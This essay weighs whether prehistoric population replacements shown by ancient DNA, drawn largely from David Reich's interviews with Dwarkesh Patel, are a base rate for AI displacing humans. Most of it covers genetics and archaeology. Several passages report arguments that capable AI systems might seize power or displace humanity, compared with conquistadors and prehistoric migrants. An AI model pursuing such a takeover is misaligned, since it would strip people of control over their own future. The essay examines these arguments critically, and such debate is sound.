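# Prehistoric Population Replacement as a Base Rate for Displacement by AI

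## Where the argument comes from and what ancient DNA measures

Ancient DNA is genetic material that researchers recover from old human remains and compare with that of other ancient and living people. It has changed the picture of prehistory mainly by revealing migrations. In many regions, the present inhabitants get only a small part of their ancestry from the people who lived there 10,000 years ago, and the rest from later arrivals. In Europe, the best-known case, farmers from Anatolia (now Turkey) largely displaced the hunter-gatherers, and from about 3000 BCE further newcomers brought in the ancestry of the Yamnaya, mobile herders of the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas.

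Some people read this history as a warning about artificial intelligence. The simplest version of their argument is that newcomers with an advantage in farming, weapons or organisation have repeatedly displaced the people they met. On this view, AI systems more capable than humans would be newcomers with a very large advantage, so humans should expect to be displaced, as the hunter-gatherers were. The argument uses prehistory as a base rate, meaning the frequency of an outcome in comparable cases, taken as a starting estimate for a new case.

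### What Reich and Patel said about AI

David Reich, a geneticist who runs an ancient DNA laboratory at Harvard, explained the findings for general readers in his 2018 book *Who We Are and How We Got Here*, which is about how human populations migrated and mixed. Reich has since called the title a bit of a bait-and-switch, because readers might expect to learn what makes humans different from other animals, and genetics had little to offer on that question.

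In August 2024 Reich gave a two-hour interview to Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast covers both history and AI. The sweeping version of the argument comes from Patel's written introduction to the episode, *How One Small Tribe Conquered the World 70,000 Years Ago*. He described a pattern that recurs throughout human history, in which a single group makes some discovery and ends up "basically wiping everyone else out". His two examples were a tribe of 1,000 to 10,000 modern humans who killed off all other human species, and the Yamnaya, who he said killed more than 90% of the Europeans of their day.

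During the interview, Patel described the successive population replacements in Europe. Reich agreed that this account was probably right at some level, but he denied that the replacements were a "triumphal march of superiority and inferiority" and called the local outcomes almost random.

Little of the conversation is about AI, and the main exchange on it concerns brain size. Some AI researchers hold that making a model bigger is enough to make it intelligent, and they cite human evolution, in which brains grew and humans came to dominate the earth. Patel asked what the genetic evidence implied for that view. Reich answered that the comparison "doesn't map on in a simple way". He said that a human brain is perhaps three times the size of a chimpanzee's, while computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude in 40 years. He also mentioned studies in which young chimpanzees and human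 infants do about equally well at logic puzzles, which suggests to some researchers that the human speciality is learning from other people. He added that he was not an expert on this.

Later Patel wondered how much of the genome describes the brain, and how that amount of information compares with the code that trains an AI model. Reich replied by describing his data on natural selection. Patel does not ask in the interview whether AI will displace humanity, and Reich does not argue that it will.

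Patel connected the two subjects more closely that December, when he was a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking and its host, Spencer Greenberg, asked why he had become so absorbed in early humans. In their conversation, published in full as *Human evolution and AI evolution* (Greenberg, 2024), Patel said that almost every meeting of two groups in Reich's book ended in "some sort of genocide". He also used "unhobbling", a term from AI forecasting, for a minor change that releases a great deal of latent ability. Such a change, probably a cultural one that let groups retain what they had learned, might explain why one small population spread across Eurasia some 50,000 to 60,000 years ago.

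Patel reported an objection by the writer Quintin Pope to carrying this over to AI. Pope had argued that early humans kept losing knowledge, so they had a great deal to gain once they stopped, whereas developers can already train each new AI model on everything the last one learned from. He therefore thought a comparable sudden leap was less likely.

Patel then turned to AI firms, his term for companies whose employees are all AIs. He expected them to outcompete human firms by a wide margin, since a firm could make any number of exact copies of its best workers. Greenberg asked whether one such firm might come to dominate. Patel compared such a firm to the small tribe that "figured something out" 60,000 years ago, and said, "I don't have a strong opinion on that yet". The rivals in that comparison are other firms, so the question was about monopoly. Human companies might well disappear in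 such a world, but neither man discussed the separate question of whether human beings would.

Reich returned to Patel's programme in May 2026 to discuss a new study of natural selection (*Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*). Patel asked whether evolution had left "more room at the top" for intelligence, given that AI developers can train for intelligence without also having to build an immune system. Reich thought there was more room for most traits, but that increasing them would make other traits worse. Again, neither mentioned displacement by AI.

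Patel made the link explicitly in October 2026, using a different kind of evidence. Introducing an interview with the military historian Si Sheppard about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, he observed that people talk about an AI takeover as if it were unprecedented science fiction. He wrote that it "would not be the first time" an alien force with better technology and diplomatic cunning took over a much larger established order. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, had already used the conquistadors to argue that a small, outnumbered force can seize a great deal very quickly, though he warned that his cases did not prove anything about AI.

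These are precedents for seizing power, which can happen without removing the population. Patel says that native people made up 99% of the conquistadors' forces. Descendants of the conquered people live in Mexico and Peru today.

*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reaches the same conclusion from fossils. It argues that over some seven million years the human lineage "out-competed, displaced, and extinguished" every other highly social ape with a brain above about 400 cubic centimetres, and that we are unlikely to be as fortunate against AI. Its argument concerns the extinction of species, whereas the European replacements took place within one species.

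*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) presents a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed partly about how AIs that "swamp humans in population size and cognitive power" would treat us. Patel's summary mentions the behaviour of current AI systems as evidence but does not mention prehistoric people.

So the argument from ancient DNA largely combines Reich's findings with Patel's generalisation. The firmest statements about AI rest on conquests and fossils instead. The argument still deserves a test, because ancient DNA covers many encounters between populations and provides a number for each, which a few famous conquests do not.

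### How geneticists estimate ancestry

Most of the DNA in an old bone comes from bacteria and fungi that colonised the body after death. The human part is often below 10% or even 1%. Reich's laboratory captures the human DNA it needs by washing each sample over short synthetic DNA fragments, which bind to DNA from more than a million positions in the human genome where people commonly differ. Reich told Patel that such methods, together with a steep fall in the cost of sequencing, increased the number of ancient human genomes from about ten in 2010 to more than 20,000 in 2026.

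Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and ten generations back the family tree has 1,024 places. A single genome contains DNA from many of those ancestors, so a few dozen skeletons can characterise a population fairly well if they are typical of it.

To estimate how much of a later population's ancestry came from newcomers, geneticists compare the frequencies of genetic variants in three groups: the earlier locals, the newcomers, and the people who lived in the region afterwards. If a share *m* of the later gene pool comes from the newcomers, then for any one variant

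later frequency = *m* × (newcomers' frequency) + (1 − *m*) × (locals' frequency)

and therefore

*m* = (locals' frequency − later frequency) / (locals' frequency − newcomers' frequency).

If a variant has a frequency of 0.9 among the locals, 0.1 among the newcomers and 0.18 in the later population, the newcomers' share of the later population's ancestry is (0.9 − 0.18) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.72 / 0.8, or 90%.

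A single variant gives an unreliable estimate. With 20 later skeletons, and so 40 copies of the relevant DNA, sampling error alone would typically put the estimate off by about eight percentage points. Frequencies also change by chance from one generation to the next, which geneticists call drift, and natural selection can make a useful variant more common regardless of who brought it. Studies therefore combine hundreds of thousands of variants. If the 90% figure is right, another variant with a frequency of 0.3 among the locals and 0.7 among the newcomers should now be close to 0.66. Migration shifts nearly all variants this way, while selection acts on particular ones. Reich and his colleague Ali Akbari attribute only about 2% of the frequency change in Europe and the Middle East over the last 18,000 years to selection for new conditions. The rest is mostly migration, mixture and drift.

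The answer also depends on who counts as a newcomer. The people who carried Yamnaya ancestry into western Europe were already mixed. Suppose that arrivals with three-quarters Yamnaya ancestry and one-quarter farmer ancestry supply 90% of a region's later gene pool. Ancestry turnover, the share that comes from newcomers, is then 90%, but Yamnaya ancestry is only 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. This is one reason Reich reports a 90% replacement in Britain, where he counts arrivals from the continent, and elsewhere tells Patel that 40 to 80% of European DNA became Yamnaya. A table of replacements that mixed the two kinds of figure could not be used as a base rate.

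The Y chromosome and mitochondrial DNA need separate treatment because each follows a single line of descent. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, while mothers pass mitochondrial DNA, a small loop of genetic material outside the cell nucleus, to all their children, though only daughters hand it on. Each traces just one of a person's 1,024 ancestors in the tenth generation back, so neither can represent ancestry as a whole. Comparing them with each other and with the rest of the genome can show whether newcomer men and women contributed differently to later generations. If newcomer men fathered every child of the next generation with local women, all the Y chromosomes in that generation would come from the newcomers, all the mitochondrial DNA would be local, and the rest of the genome would be half and half.

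Something similar happened in the Americas. Reich told Patel that in Colombia today, about 95% of Y chromosomes are European and about 95% of mitochondrial DNA is Native American. In Bronze Age Iberia, newcomers contributed about 40% of the ancestry, yet the local Y chromosomes disappeared. Someone who looked only at the Y chromosomes would wrongly conclude that the newcomers had replaced everyone.

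### Turnover and killing

An ancestry share measures how much of a later population's ancestry comes from each earlier group. It depends on how many newcomers came, how many children each group raised, who had children with whom, and who died early, so quite different histories can produce the same 90% share.

Ancient DNA can show a population replacement even where there was no violence, because a small difference in the number of surviving children compounds over generations. If a valley has 9,000 locals and 1,000 newcomers who never fight or intermarry, the ratio of newcomers to locals must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, for the newcomers to become 90% of the population. Over 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, this requires the newcomers to raise only about 12% more surviving children per head than the locals in each generation.

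A modest edge in fertility could not have produced the same swing as quickly as it happened in Britain. Reich puts the turnover there at about a century, or four generations, so the newcomers would have needed three times as many surviving children per head as the locals in every generation. Either many people arrived or many locals died, and quite possibly both.

Even evidence of many deaths would not show that people were killed, since disease could have caused them. Other researchers found DNA of *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, in 5 to 10% of about 100 people who lived on the steppe and in Europe 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. The true rate was probably higher, since the method detects the bacterium in only about a quarter of known victims of the medieval Black Death. Based on these data, Reich thinks plague caused a quarter to a half of all deaths in the period, and he suggested to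 Patel that it may have disrupted farming societies enough to let others move in. This is a conjecture, and plague also killed steppe people.

Burial customs may also bias the sample. Some archaeologists point out that Britain's earlier inhabitants cremated their dead, while the newcomers buried theirs. Cremation leaves little DNA, so locals who lived on beside the newcomers could be missing from the record, which would make the change look more abrupt than it was. Reich gives this limited weight because unpublished data from the Netherlands, which include remains from before and after the same newcomers arrived, show very little continuity.

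Mixture can even cause an expanding group to lose most of its own ancestry. When a small number of pioneers move into inhabited country and occasionally have children with the locals, local ancestry builds up at the front. If each step forward replaces a tenth of the pioneers' remaining ancestry, about 5% is left after 28 steps. Reich described this process to Patel as a possible origin of the Neanderthals, in a model he thought was probably wrong, and called the outcome a "95% population replacement". The people at the far end would still be descended from the pioneers, and might still make the same kinds of tools as the pioneers did.

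None of this rules out massacre. The loss of the male lines in Iberia is hard to reconcile with a peaceful merger on equal terms. Reich notes that a similar pattern in Colombia has a written history, and that events there were far from friendly. He told Patel that a difference between the male and female lines proves that the two groups did not mix symmetrically, but that the cause could be violence, women's choice of partners, or a migration made up mostly of men. Patel therefore treats a figure near the top of the range for ancestry turnover as a death toll when he claims that the Yamnaya "killed off" more than 90% of Europeans.

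## The case that newcomers usually displace the people they meet

Patel's remark that almost every meeting of two groups ended in "some sort of genocide" was his own summary of Reich's book. The one example he gave Greenberg was that Native Americans descend mainly from one founding population, and the only other early group to leave a trace in their DNA, known as Population Y, survives in the Amazon. Patel said the jungle slowed the larger group's advance, so the two had time to interbreed before the larger one could hunt everybody down. He reasoned that if one group needed a jungle to survive, groups without such a refuge would usually have died.

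Reich's position is more careful. *David Reich on migration, mixed ancestries, and ancient DNA*, a summary from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, reports his view that people living in a place today are "almost never the direct descendants" of those who lived there before. This leaves open how the earlier people disappeared, and "direct" has to mean something like "unmixed", since a population with 60% local ancestry still descends from the locals.

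The strongest version of the case relies on ancestry shares and doesn't require genocide. When people with a new way of life entered a region of prehistoric Europe, their ancestry usually came to predominate there, exceeding 90% in some places. This happened to hunter-gatherers when farmers arrived, and later to the farmers when another group arrived. According to a 2022 profile of Reich in Harvard Magazine, Britain alone has had at least five major waves of migration in 10,000 years, three of which replaced nearly all of the existing population.

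### Farmers and hunter-gatherers

Farming spread across Europe from Anatolia at roughly one kilometre a year. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its arrival brought an ancestry turnover of 70 to 100% in most regions between 6500 and 4000 BCE. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, a study of 56 Stone Age people from central and eastern Europe, also found that population turnover drove the change to farming almost everywhere, with the lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine as the exception.

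Archaeologists had long considered another possibility, that hunter-gatherers learned farming from their neighbours, in which case farming would have spread while ancestry stayed much the same. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) tested how much of this could have happened. They used a map of Europe that could feed many more farmers than hunter-gatherers, and simulated individual people who moved a few kilometres a year, competed for food, had children and died. They then varied how readily hunter-gatherers took up farming to find the rate that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 real Neolithic Europeans.

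In the best fit, about one farmer in 1,000 at the edge of the expansion converted a hunter-gatherer each year, and such learning accounted for only about 0.5% of the speed at which farming spread. The estimate hardly changed when the team varied the map, the death rates or the period the skeletons came from. When they ruled out learning and let intermarriage alone explain the surviving local ancestry, more than 98% of matings had to be within each group. So farmers brought farming into Europe themselves, and few of the people already there joined them.

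The same simulations show that migration alone does not guarantee a turnover. With a learning rate only five times higher, farming would still have spread mainly because farmers moved, but their ancestry would not have taken over most of the continent. Locals who joined at the front would have had farming children, who would have carried local ancestry onward. The farmers' genetic success therefore depended on both their numbers and the two groups keeping apart.

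Those numbers could have produced a very high turnover without any killing. An early version of the model starts with hunter-gatherers at one-twentieth of the farmers' population density. If every hunter-gatherer survived, their numbers held steady, and they eventually merged with farmers who outnumbered them 20 to one, they would supply one part in 21 of the later gene pool. The turnover would be about 95%.

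### The steppe expansion

This explanation does not work for the next newcomers, who were herders from the steppe. By 3000 BCE farmers had settled much of Europe densely, and herders need a lot of land per person. Many archaeologists therefore doubted that the herders could have had much effect on the population. Reich gave Patel the example of the Mughals and the British, who each ruled India for a long time and had hardly any demographic impact.

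Two studies published in 2015, one led by Wolfgang Haak and the other by Morten Allentoft, showed a different pattern in Europe. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* (Armit and Reich 2021) summarises their finding that between about 3000 and 2600 BCE, people who derived most of their ancestry from the Yamnaya or their close relatives spread into northern and central Europe. Archaeologists call them the Corded Ware culture, after their cord-impressed pots. Reich puts the replacement at 70% or more in what is now Germany and 50 to 90% across most of Europe. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew had argued that Anatolian farmers spread the Indo-European languages, partly because steppe herders seemed too few to have done so, but he later said he had been wrong.

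Both expansions reached Denmark. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) reports the genomes of people who lived there over some 7,300 years. For more than half of that time, the inhabitants were hunter-gatherers whose tools changed markedly while their ancestry did not, so new tools need not mean new people. Then, around 3900 BCE, farmers arrived, and ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed abruptly. People began to get most of their protein from the land instead of the sea, and the old forest shrank.

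Local hunter-gatherers contributed less than about 10% of the ancestry of later Danish farmers, and only some of those farmers had any local ancestry. One man of hunter-gatherer descent, buried at Dragsholm, had a farmer's diet and grave goods, so it was possible to join the newcomers. Few locals seem to have joined, or few of those who joined left descendants who were sampled.

The farmers' ancestry then predominated for about 1,000 years. People with steppe ancestry were living in Denmark by about 2650 BCE, and the later population got about 60 to 85% of its ancestry from the steppe. Most of the rest came from farmers further east, and 3 to 18% came from local farmers. Anne Birgitte Nielsen, one of the researchers, told Archaeology that she was most surprised by "how complete and fast these turnovers are".

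Neither Danish turnover has a known cause. Allentoft and colleagues say they do not know how the hunter-gatherers disappeared. For the later turnover, they point to plague, archaeological signs of violence, and evidence that populations in central and northern Europe were falling before the newcomers came. If so, that earlier decline may explain much of the newcomers' success.

### Britain

Britain is the most extreme of the well-studied steppe cases. Bell Beaker pottery appeared there from about 2450 BCE, along with single burials, copper and gold. Armit and Reich report that none of the 51 people sampled from before the change had any steppe ancestry, while all 37 people buried with Beaker objects and all 67 from the following centuries had a large amount. The newcomers replaced an estimated 93% of the gene pool. New mitochondrial lineages arrived along with new Y chromosomes, so women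 had crossed the sea as well as men.

Olalde and colleagues estimate that local farmers supplied at most 8% of British ancestry by the Early Bronze Age, and possibly none, which makes the replacement 90 to 100%. They have since identified the lower Rhine and Meuse as the newcomers' likely homeland.

A study of 30 people from 12 burial sites in southwestern England fits this pattern (Vuković, Bernhardsson and colleagues, *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers*, August 2026). All 15 who lived before 3100 BCE resembled earlier European farmers, while all 15 who lived after about 2550 BCE resembled people of the steppe. Some of the later group lay in tombs that the earlier people had built more than 1,000 years before.

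### Why speed matters

The faster a replacement was, the harder it is to explain by differences in family size. As in the valley described earlier, newcomers who go from 10% to 90% of a population must raise their ratio to the locals 81-fold. If each newcomer leaves *w* times as many surviving children as each local, the ratio is multiplied by *w* in every generation, so over *t* generations

*w* = 81^(1/*t*).

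With generations of 25 years, this gives:

| Time taken | Generations | Surviving children per newcomer, relative to a local |
|---|---|---|
| 700 years | 28 | 1.17 |
| 500 years | 20 | 1.25 |
| 350 years | 14 | 1.37 |
| 100 years | 4 | 3.00 |

Better food or fewer infant deaths might give one group a 25% advantage, but a threefold advantage is harder to explain. If 1,000 newcomers doubled their numbers every generation, which is very fast growth for any premodern population, they would number 16,000 after a century. For the 9,000 locals to end up as a tenth of the population, they would have to shrink to about 1,800 in the same period. Killing, disease, hunger or flight would have to remove four-fifths of them, because large families among the newcomers could not account for that decline.

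The calculation assumes that the groups do not mix and that no more newcomers arrive after the start. Continued immigration would make a fast replacement easier. If enough people had crossed the sea to make up half the population at the start, the ratio would need to rise only ninefold, and an advantage of 73% per generation would achieve that in a century. Mixing makes replacement harder, because once everyone has similar mixed ancestry, there is no separate group left to outgrow the other.

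The number of locals matters too. Armit and Reich find little evidence that people grew cereals in Britain between about 2900 and 2450 BCE, and woodland was growing back. The population may have been small, despite the great monuments people built, and newcomers may have found much land that hardly anyone was using. A few thousand migrants would have changed such a population much more than a larger one.

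The change may also have taken longer than a century. Reich gave Patel that figure, but with Armit he wrote more cautiously of "a few centuries". He and Armit set out two competing hypotheses. Under the first, Beaker Colonisation, migrants brought steppe ancestry and Beaker customs together between about 2450 and 2100 BCE, perhaps within a much shorter part of that period. Under the second, Steppe Drift, people with steppe ancestry arrived gradually from as early as 2700 BCE until as late as 2000 BCE, and the pottery spread separately. Steppe Drift requires an advantage of only 17% per generation, far less than the threefold advantage. The skeletons from southwestern England are not enough to establish which hypothesis is right, because burials of any kind are scarce in the centuries before 2550 BCE.

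### The missing cremations

The cremation objection to the British figure also concerns scarce burials. The earlier inhabitants practised cremation and probably had other customs, such as leaving bodies exposed, that left little trace, so geneticists may have sampled the immigrants and missed a local majority living beside them.

Armit and Reich answer by looking at later generations. If a large local population had survived undetected, its descendants would have kept having children with the migrants' descendants, and local ancestry would have risen again to a substantial share. It did rise slightly by the Middle Bronze Age, but steppe ancestry remained overwhelmingly dominant.

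The second answer comes from the Netherlands, which Reich cited to Patel before his team published the data. People there seldom cremated their dead before the Beaker period, so a change in burial customs cannot have produced the 82 to 87% turnover that Olalde and colleagues found.

Both answers are convincing about the size of the replacement but do much less to establish its speed. Reich told Patel that the Beaker people displaced others in "well less than a century", but the published Dutch study allows for a gap of possibly several centuries between the last people sampled before the change and the first sampled after it. Olalde and colleagues accept that the change there could have been gradual. In Britain, Armit and Reich also accept that groups without steppe ancestry may have lived on for several centuries, either in districts nobody has sampled or among people who did not bury their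 dead. The evidence for a replacement of 90% or more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it happened within a single lifetime.

### Iberia and the question of violence

Newcomers replaced about 40% of Iberia's ancestry, less than half the share they replaced in Britain. Iberia still supports the case for displacement because its local male lines had almost disappeared by about 2000 BCE.

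Some scholars suggest that Iberian women preferred the newcomers as partners. Reich replies with his comparison to Colombia and also points to the speed of the change. It took about 500 years across the whole peninsula, but better data show that it was very quick in each place, first in the south and somewhat later in the centre.

Local speed matters here for the same reason as in Britain. If the newcomers' Y chromosomes began at 40% in some district, they could reach 99% in 500 years if the men who carried them had about 28% more surviving sons in each generation than other men. Inherited wealth or status could produce that difference if women or their families chose better-off men. To reach 99% in four generations, the carriers would need three and a half times as many surviving sons as other men. Preference alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, though a rigid hierarchy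 might produce it without a massacre.

Reich does not claim to have settled the question, though he does not rule out genocide. The loss of male lines does not show that every local man died childless, since some may have had only daughters. *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* reports that Neolithic male lines persisted in Orkney even though the islands' population was substantially replaced by the Bronze Age.

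Reich rejects the idea that the winners had better genes. He thinks that culture and social organisation matter most when two peoples meet, and in Harvard Magazine he gave the example of the Nuer and the Dinka of Sudan, who were genetically similar. Nuer men had to give so many cows to a bride's family that young men often stole them from the Dinka, and they also took women and children captive. In the mid-nineteenth century this raiding helped the Nuer expand at the Dinka's expense. Reich suspects that something similar happened in Bronze Age Europe, where reconstructions of Indo-European myth suggest that young men formed raiding bands before settling down. Such raiding would explain how small groups with no common ruler could displace others across a continent, but the evidence for it is indirect.

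Skeletons could provide more direct evidence. In Britain, many from the earlier Neolithic show lethal injuries, but Armit and Reich know of little such evidence from when the Beaker people arrived, with no mass graves, battle sites or increase in violent injury. They take this as a reason to doubt a large-scale invasion. But because the local people of that time rarely left skeletons to examine, newcomers could have killed many of them without leaving much skeletal evidence.

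## The case that mixture, survival and chance matter as much

Nobody seriously disputes the high population turnover in Denmark and Britain. The disagreement is about how typical it was, and why one group's ancestry spread while another's disappeared. Reich denied that the record was a "triumphal march", describing a process in which disasters and chance meetings often decided who was left, and later arrivals displaced many of the winners. In a lecture covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Claims of pure bloodlines?*, he also said that mixing is "in fact the rule" when people meet others quite different from themselves.

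Bret Devereaux, an ancient historian who writes the blog ACOUP, goes further in *Fireside Friday, February 6, 2026 (On Ancient Migrations)*. He argues that migrations "did not always or even usually mass-replace existing populations", and that scholars long believed otherwise because they relied on misleading evidence. Ancient writers reported that Rome had annihilated the Spanish town of Numantia in 133 BCE, yet later authors list it as a major town of the same people. Nineteenth-century scholars inferred invasions from changes in language, although people often learn a more useful language from their neighbours. The Norman conquest gave England a new ruling class but left the peasantry largely unchanged.

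Most of these examples involve states, which need living peasants to tax, so they are a weak guide to what herders or early farmers did. Devereaux accepts that the first farmers displaced almost all of Europe's hunter-gatherers. He notes that plenty of farmer DNA survives in Europeans today, so the steppe migrants did not wipe the farmers out. That is true of Europe as a whole but can mislead about a single region. In *Continental influx and pervasive matrilocality in Iron Age Britain*, Cassidy, Russell and colleagues (2025) put early farmer ancestry in Iron Age England and Wales at about 40%. Britain's own farmers had supplied at most 8% of the gene pool after the Beaker migration. Most of the remaining farmer ancestry came from people on the continent who already had farmer ancestors there.

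### The lower Rhine and Meuse

The region from which Britain's Beaker people probably came has a much more complicated history than Britain. Olalde and colleagues studied the genomes of 112 people who lived in the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany between 8500 and 1700 BCE. Farmers of Anatolian descent reached the south of this area around 5500 BCE and settled on its fertile loess, a wind-blown soil. The river dunes, peat bogs and deltas further north were poor land for that kind of farming but rich in fish and game. The people there eventually took up some farming but still got most of their food by hunting, fishing and gathering.

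In the wetlands and along the rivers, hunter-gatherer ancestry settled at 40 to 50% and stayed high until about 2500 BCE, some 3,000 years later than in most of Europe. The mixing was uneven at first. At one early site, a mother and daughter had only hunter-gatherer ancestry, while two other people already had more than a third of their ancestry from farmers.

All 43 men sampled from the earlier farming period carried Y chromosomes typical of hunter-gatherers, but 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages, which are inherited from mothers, came from farmers. Olalde and colleagues infer that hunter-gatherer communities took in farmer women, who probably brought knowledge of farming with them. The DNA cannot show whether the women came willingly.

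A small, steady flow of women would have been enough. Suppose that in every generation one mother in 20 comes from a farming community and all the fathers are local. The local share of mitochondrial DNA then falls by 5% per generation. The local share of the rest of the genome falls by only 2.5%, because half of it comes from the fathers. After *t* generations the local shares are

mitochondrial DNA = 0.95^*t*, rest of the genome = 0.975^*t*, Y chromosomes = 1.

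After 24 generations, or about 600 years, 29% of the mitochondrial DNA, 100% of the Y chromosomes and 54% of the rest of the genome would be local. The real figures are 30%, 100% and 40 to 50%. So newcomers can supply half of a population's ancestry while the local communities stay where they are and absorb them.

The next change was smaller still. In much of Europe, Corded Ware pottery arrived with a great deal of steppe ancestry. The wetland people began using the pottery in their existing settlements but did not adopt the burial customs that usually went with it. We have DNA from three people in these settlements. One, a woman, had no steppe ancestry. The other two got 12 to 16% of their ancestry from Corded Ware people, and one of them, a man, also had a Corded Ware Y chromosome. A single immigrant could have left this pattern. If he, his son and his grandson all had children with local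 women, his great-grandchildren would get an eighth of their ancestry from him. But the sample is very small, and no DNA survives from the nearby uplands, where Corded Ware burial mounds did appear.

The turnover of 82 to 87% came only with the Bell Beaker people, after 2500 BCE. The newcomers included both sexes, and the 13 Beaker people sampled so far got the rest of their ancestry from the region's older population. This older ancestry then reached Britain, where Rhine-Meuse people with the same unusually large hunter-gatherer component contributed 12 to 19% of the ancestry in the main group of Beaker burials. Some descendants of the wetland people, who had been mostly replaced in their own region, therefore helped to replace the farmers of Britain.

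Reich described these hunter-gatherers to Patel as an example of people whose refuge eventually failed. He compared them to the mammoths that survived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, for about 10,000 years after most others had died out, and said that such groups are "gone soon enough, once something happens". This supports the displacement view, but the wetland people held out for some 120 generations because the farmers' advantage depended on a particular kind of land.

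### When the people with the advantage lost

The dates are against another claim in Patel's introduction, that the Yamnaya "destroyed the Indus Valley Civilization". The Yamnaya culture had ended by about 2600 BCE, when the great Indus cities were still young, and those cities declined only after about 1900 BCE. The steppe people who did reach South Asia were later herders with Yamnaya ancestry.

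They also did not replace the population. *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India* models most Indians as a mixture of three ancestries: one related to early Iranian farmers, one from South Asian hunter-gatherers, and one from the steppe. This model fits more than 90% of the people on the main spectrum of Indian ancestry, and 22 individuals fit a model with no steppe ancestry. Steppe ancestry is a minority share in most groups. These shares rule out a replacement like Britain's, but they cannot show whether anyone sacked an Indus city, since a state can fall while its people survive.

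Even so, hundreds of millions of people in South Asia speak Indo-Aryan languages, which most linguists trace to the steppe. *A genetic chronology for the Indian Subcontinent points to heavily sex-biased dispersals* notes a rival view that these languages arrived thousands of years earlier with the first farmers. If the steppe account is right, the newcomers' language spread much further than their ancestry did, as Devereaux would expect.

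The first settlers of Vanuatu, in the southwest Pacific, invented the decisive seafaring technology but lost most of their share of the gene pool to people who copied it. Reich told Patel that the islands were empty until about 3,000 years ago, when people of almost entirely East Asian ancestry arrived from Taiwan by way of the Philippines, using outrigger canoes that could sail long distances. People from New Guinea and the nearby Bismarck Archipelago had lived within reach of the open Pacific for tens of thousands of years without settling it. They then adopted the new seafaring culture, and about 2,500 years ago they moved into Vanuatu in large numbers, most of them men. Today only about 10% of the islanders' DNA comes from the first settlers, a turnover as large as Britain's.

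Reich suspects that something similar happened to the Yamnaya. Their way of life suited open grassland, and their expansion stopped on the Hungarian plain, where the grassland ends. The Corded Ware people, whose culture was quite different, carried steppe ancestry into the forests of Europe. Reich thinks it most likely that communities of mostly Corded Ware men took in women from the Yamnaya and from farming groups, and then expanded. Early Corded Ware sites in Czechia contain women from both groups. He told Patel that the Yamnaya "actually lose out in that interaction". If he is right, Yamnaya DNA spread across Europe partly because another group absorbed them, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's picture of Yamnaya horsemen killing off the Europeans.

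### Neanderthals and the first modern Europeans

Patel's other main example is the small tribe of modern humans who, he says, killed off every other human species. Neanderthals did disappear as a separate population, and people outside Africa get only about 2% of their DNA from them. But this does not amount to a 98% replacement if, as Reich told Patel, 10 to 20% of non-Africans' ancestors of about 70,000 years ago were Neanderthals.

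The two figures differ because of natural selection. Neanderthals had lived for about half a million years in small populations, where slightly harmful mutations tend to accumulate. After they mixed with modern humans, people who inherited more of these mutations left fewer descendants, so Neanderthal DNA became rarer. Selection had to remove four-fifths of it to reduce its share from 10% to 2%, or nine-tenths to reduce it from 20% to 2%. The standard method of estimating ancestry would therefore greatly understate how many Neanderthals joined the mixed population. Reich even suggested that non-Africans might be Neanderthals whom "waves and waves" of incoming modern humans gradually transformed.

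Modern humans outlasted the Neanderthals, but most of the modern human groups involved died out too. Researchers have recovered DNA from only a couple of dozen members of the first modern human groups in Europe and western Siberia, who lived 45,000 to 40,000 years ago. Many of them had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous two to eight generations. Reich says that these groups all died out and that most of the ancestry of later Eurasians comes from another wave, which left the Near East after 39,000 years ago. He compares the process to a forest fire that throws out sparks, most of which go out.

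### Long periods without replacement

Replacements attract attention, while centuries in which newcomers arrive and the population stays much the same do not. Britain after the Beaker migration is a good example. Cassidy and colleagues estimated how much of the ancestry of Iron Age people, who lived between about 800 BCE and 50 CE, came from the Britons of 2500 to 1500 BCE:

| Region | Ancestry from Early Bronze Age Britain |
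|---|---|
| Scotland | 92% |
| Northern England | 88% |
| Southwest England | 78% |
| England and Wales, average | 73% |
| Hampshire, on the south coast | 60% |

An earlier study had put the replacement in England and Wales at about half. Cassidy and colleagues found 73% continuity with one method and 75% with a second, so their lower estimate of replacement does not depend on one technique. The south coast had been in close contact with the continent for centuries, and Julius Caesar wrote that people from Gaul had settled there. The settlers' ancestry built up over many generations without becoming the majority.

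The same study is also relevant to the lost male lines of Iberia. At Winterborne Kingston in Dorset, 24 of 34 related people shared one rare mitochondrial lineage, while the Y chromosomes varied, because women stayed in the community and husbands moved in from elsewhere. Marriage customs can therefore make male and female lines differ sharply without conquest, although a custom of this kind would not make a whole region's Y chromosomes vanish.

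### Why populations fell

Some populations may already have been declining before newcomers replaced them. Between about 3300 and 2900 BCE, radiocarbon-dated human remains became scarcer across much of northern Europe, and people stopped building large stone tombs. Archaeologists call this the Neolithic decline. Some think farmers exhausted the soil and cleared too much forest, while others blame disease, especially plague.

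The strongest evidence for plague comes from tombs in Sweden and Denmark. In *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*, Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues (2024) report the plague bacterium in 18 of 108 people, or 17%. At the Swedish tomb of Frälsegården the rate was 28%. Many of the dead there belonged to a single family, and the team traced three separate outbreaks through its family tree in about 120 years. One strain appeared only in the last two generations of one branch, which it may have wiped out.

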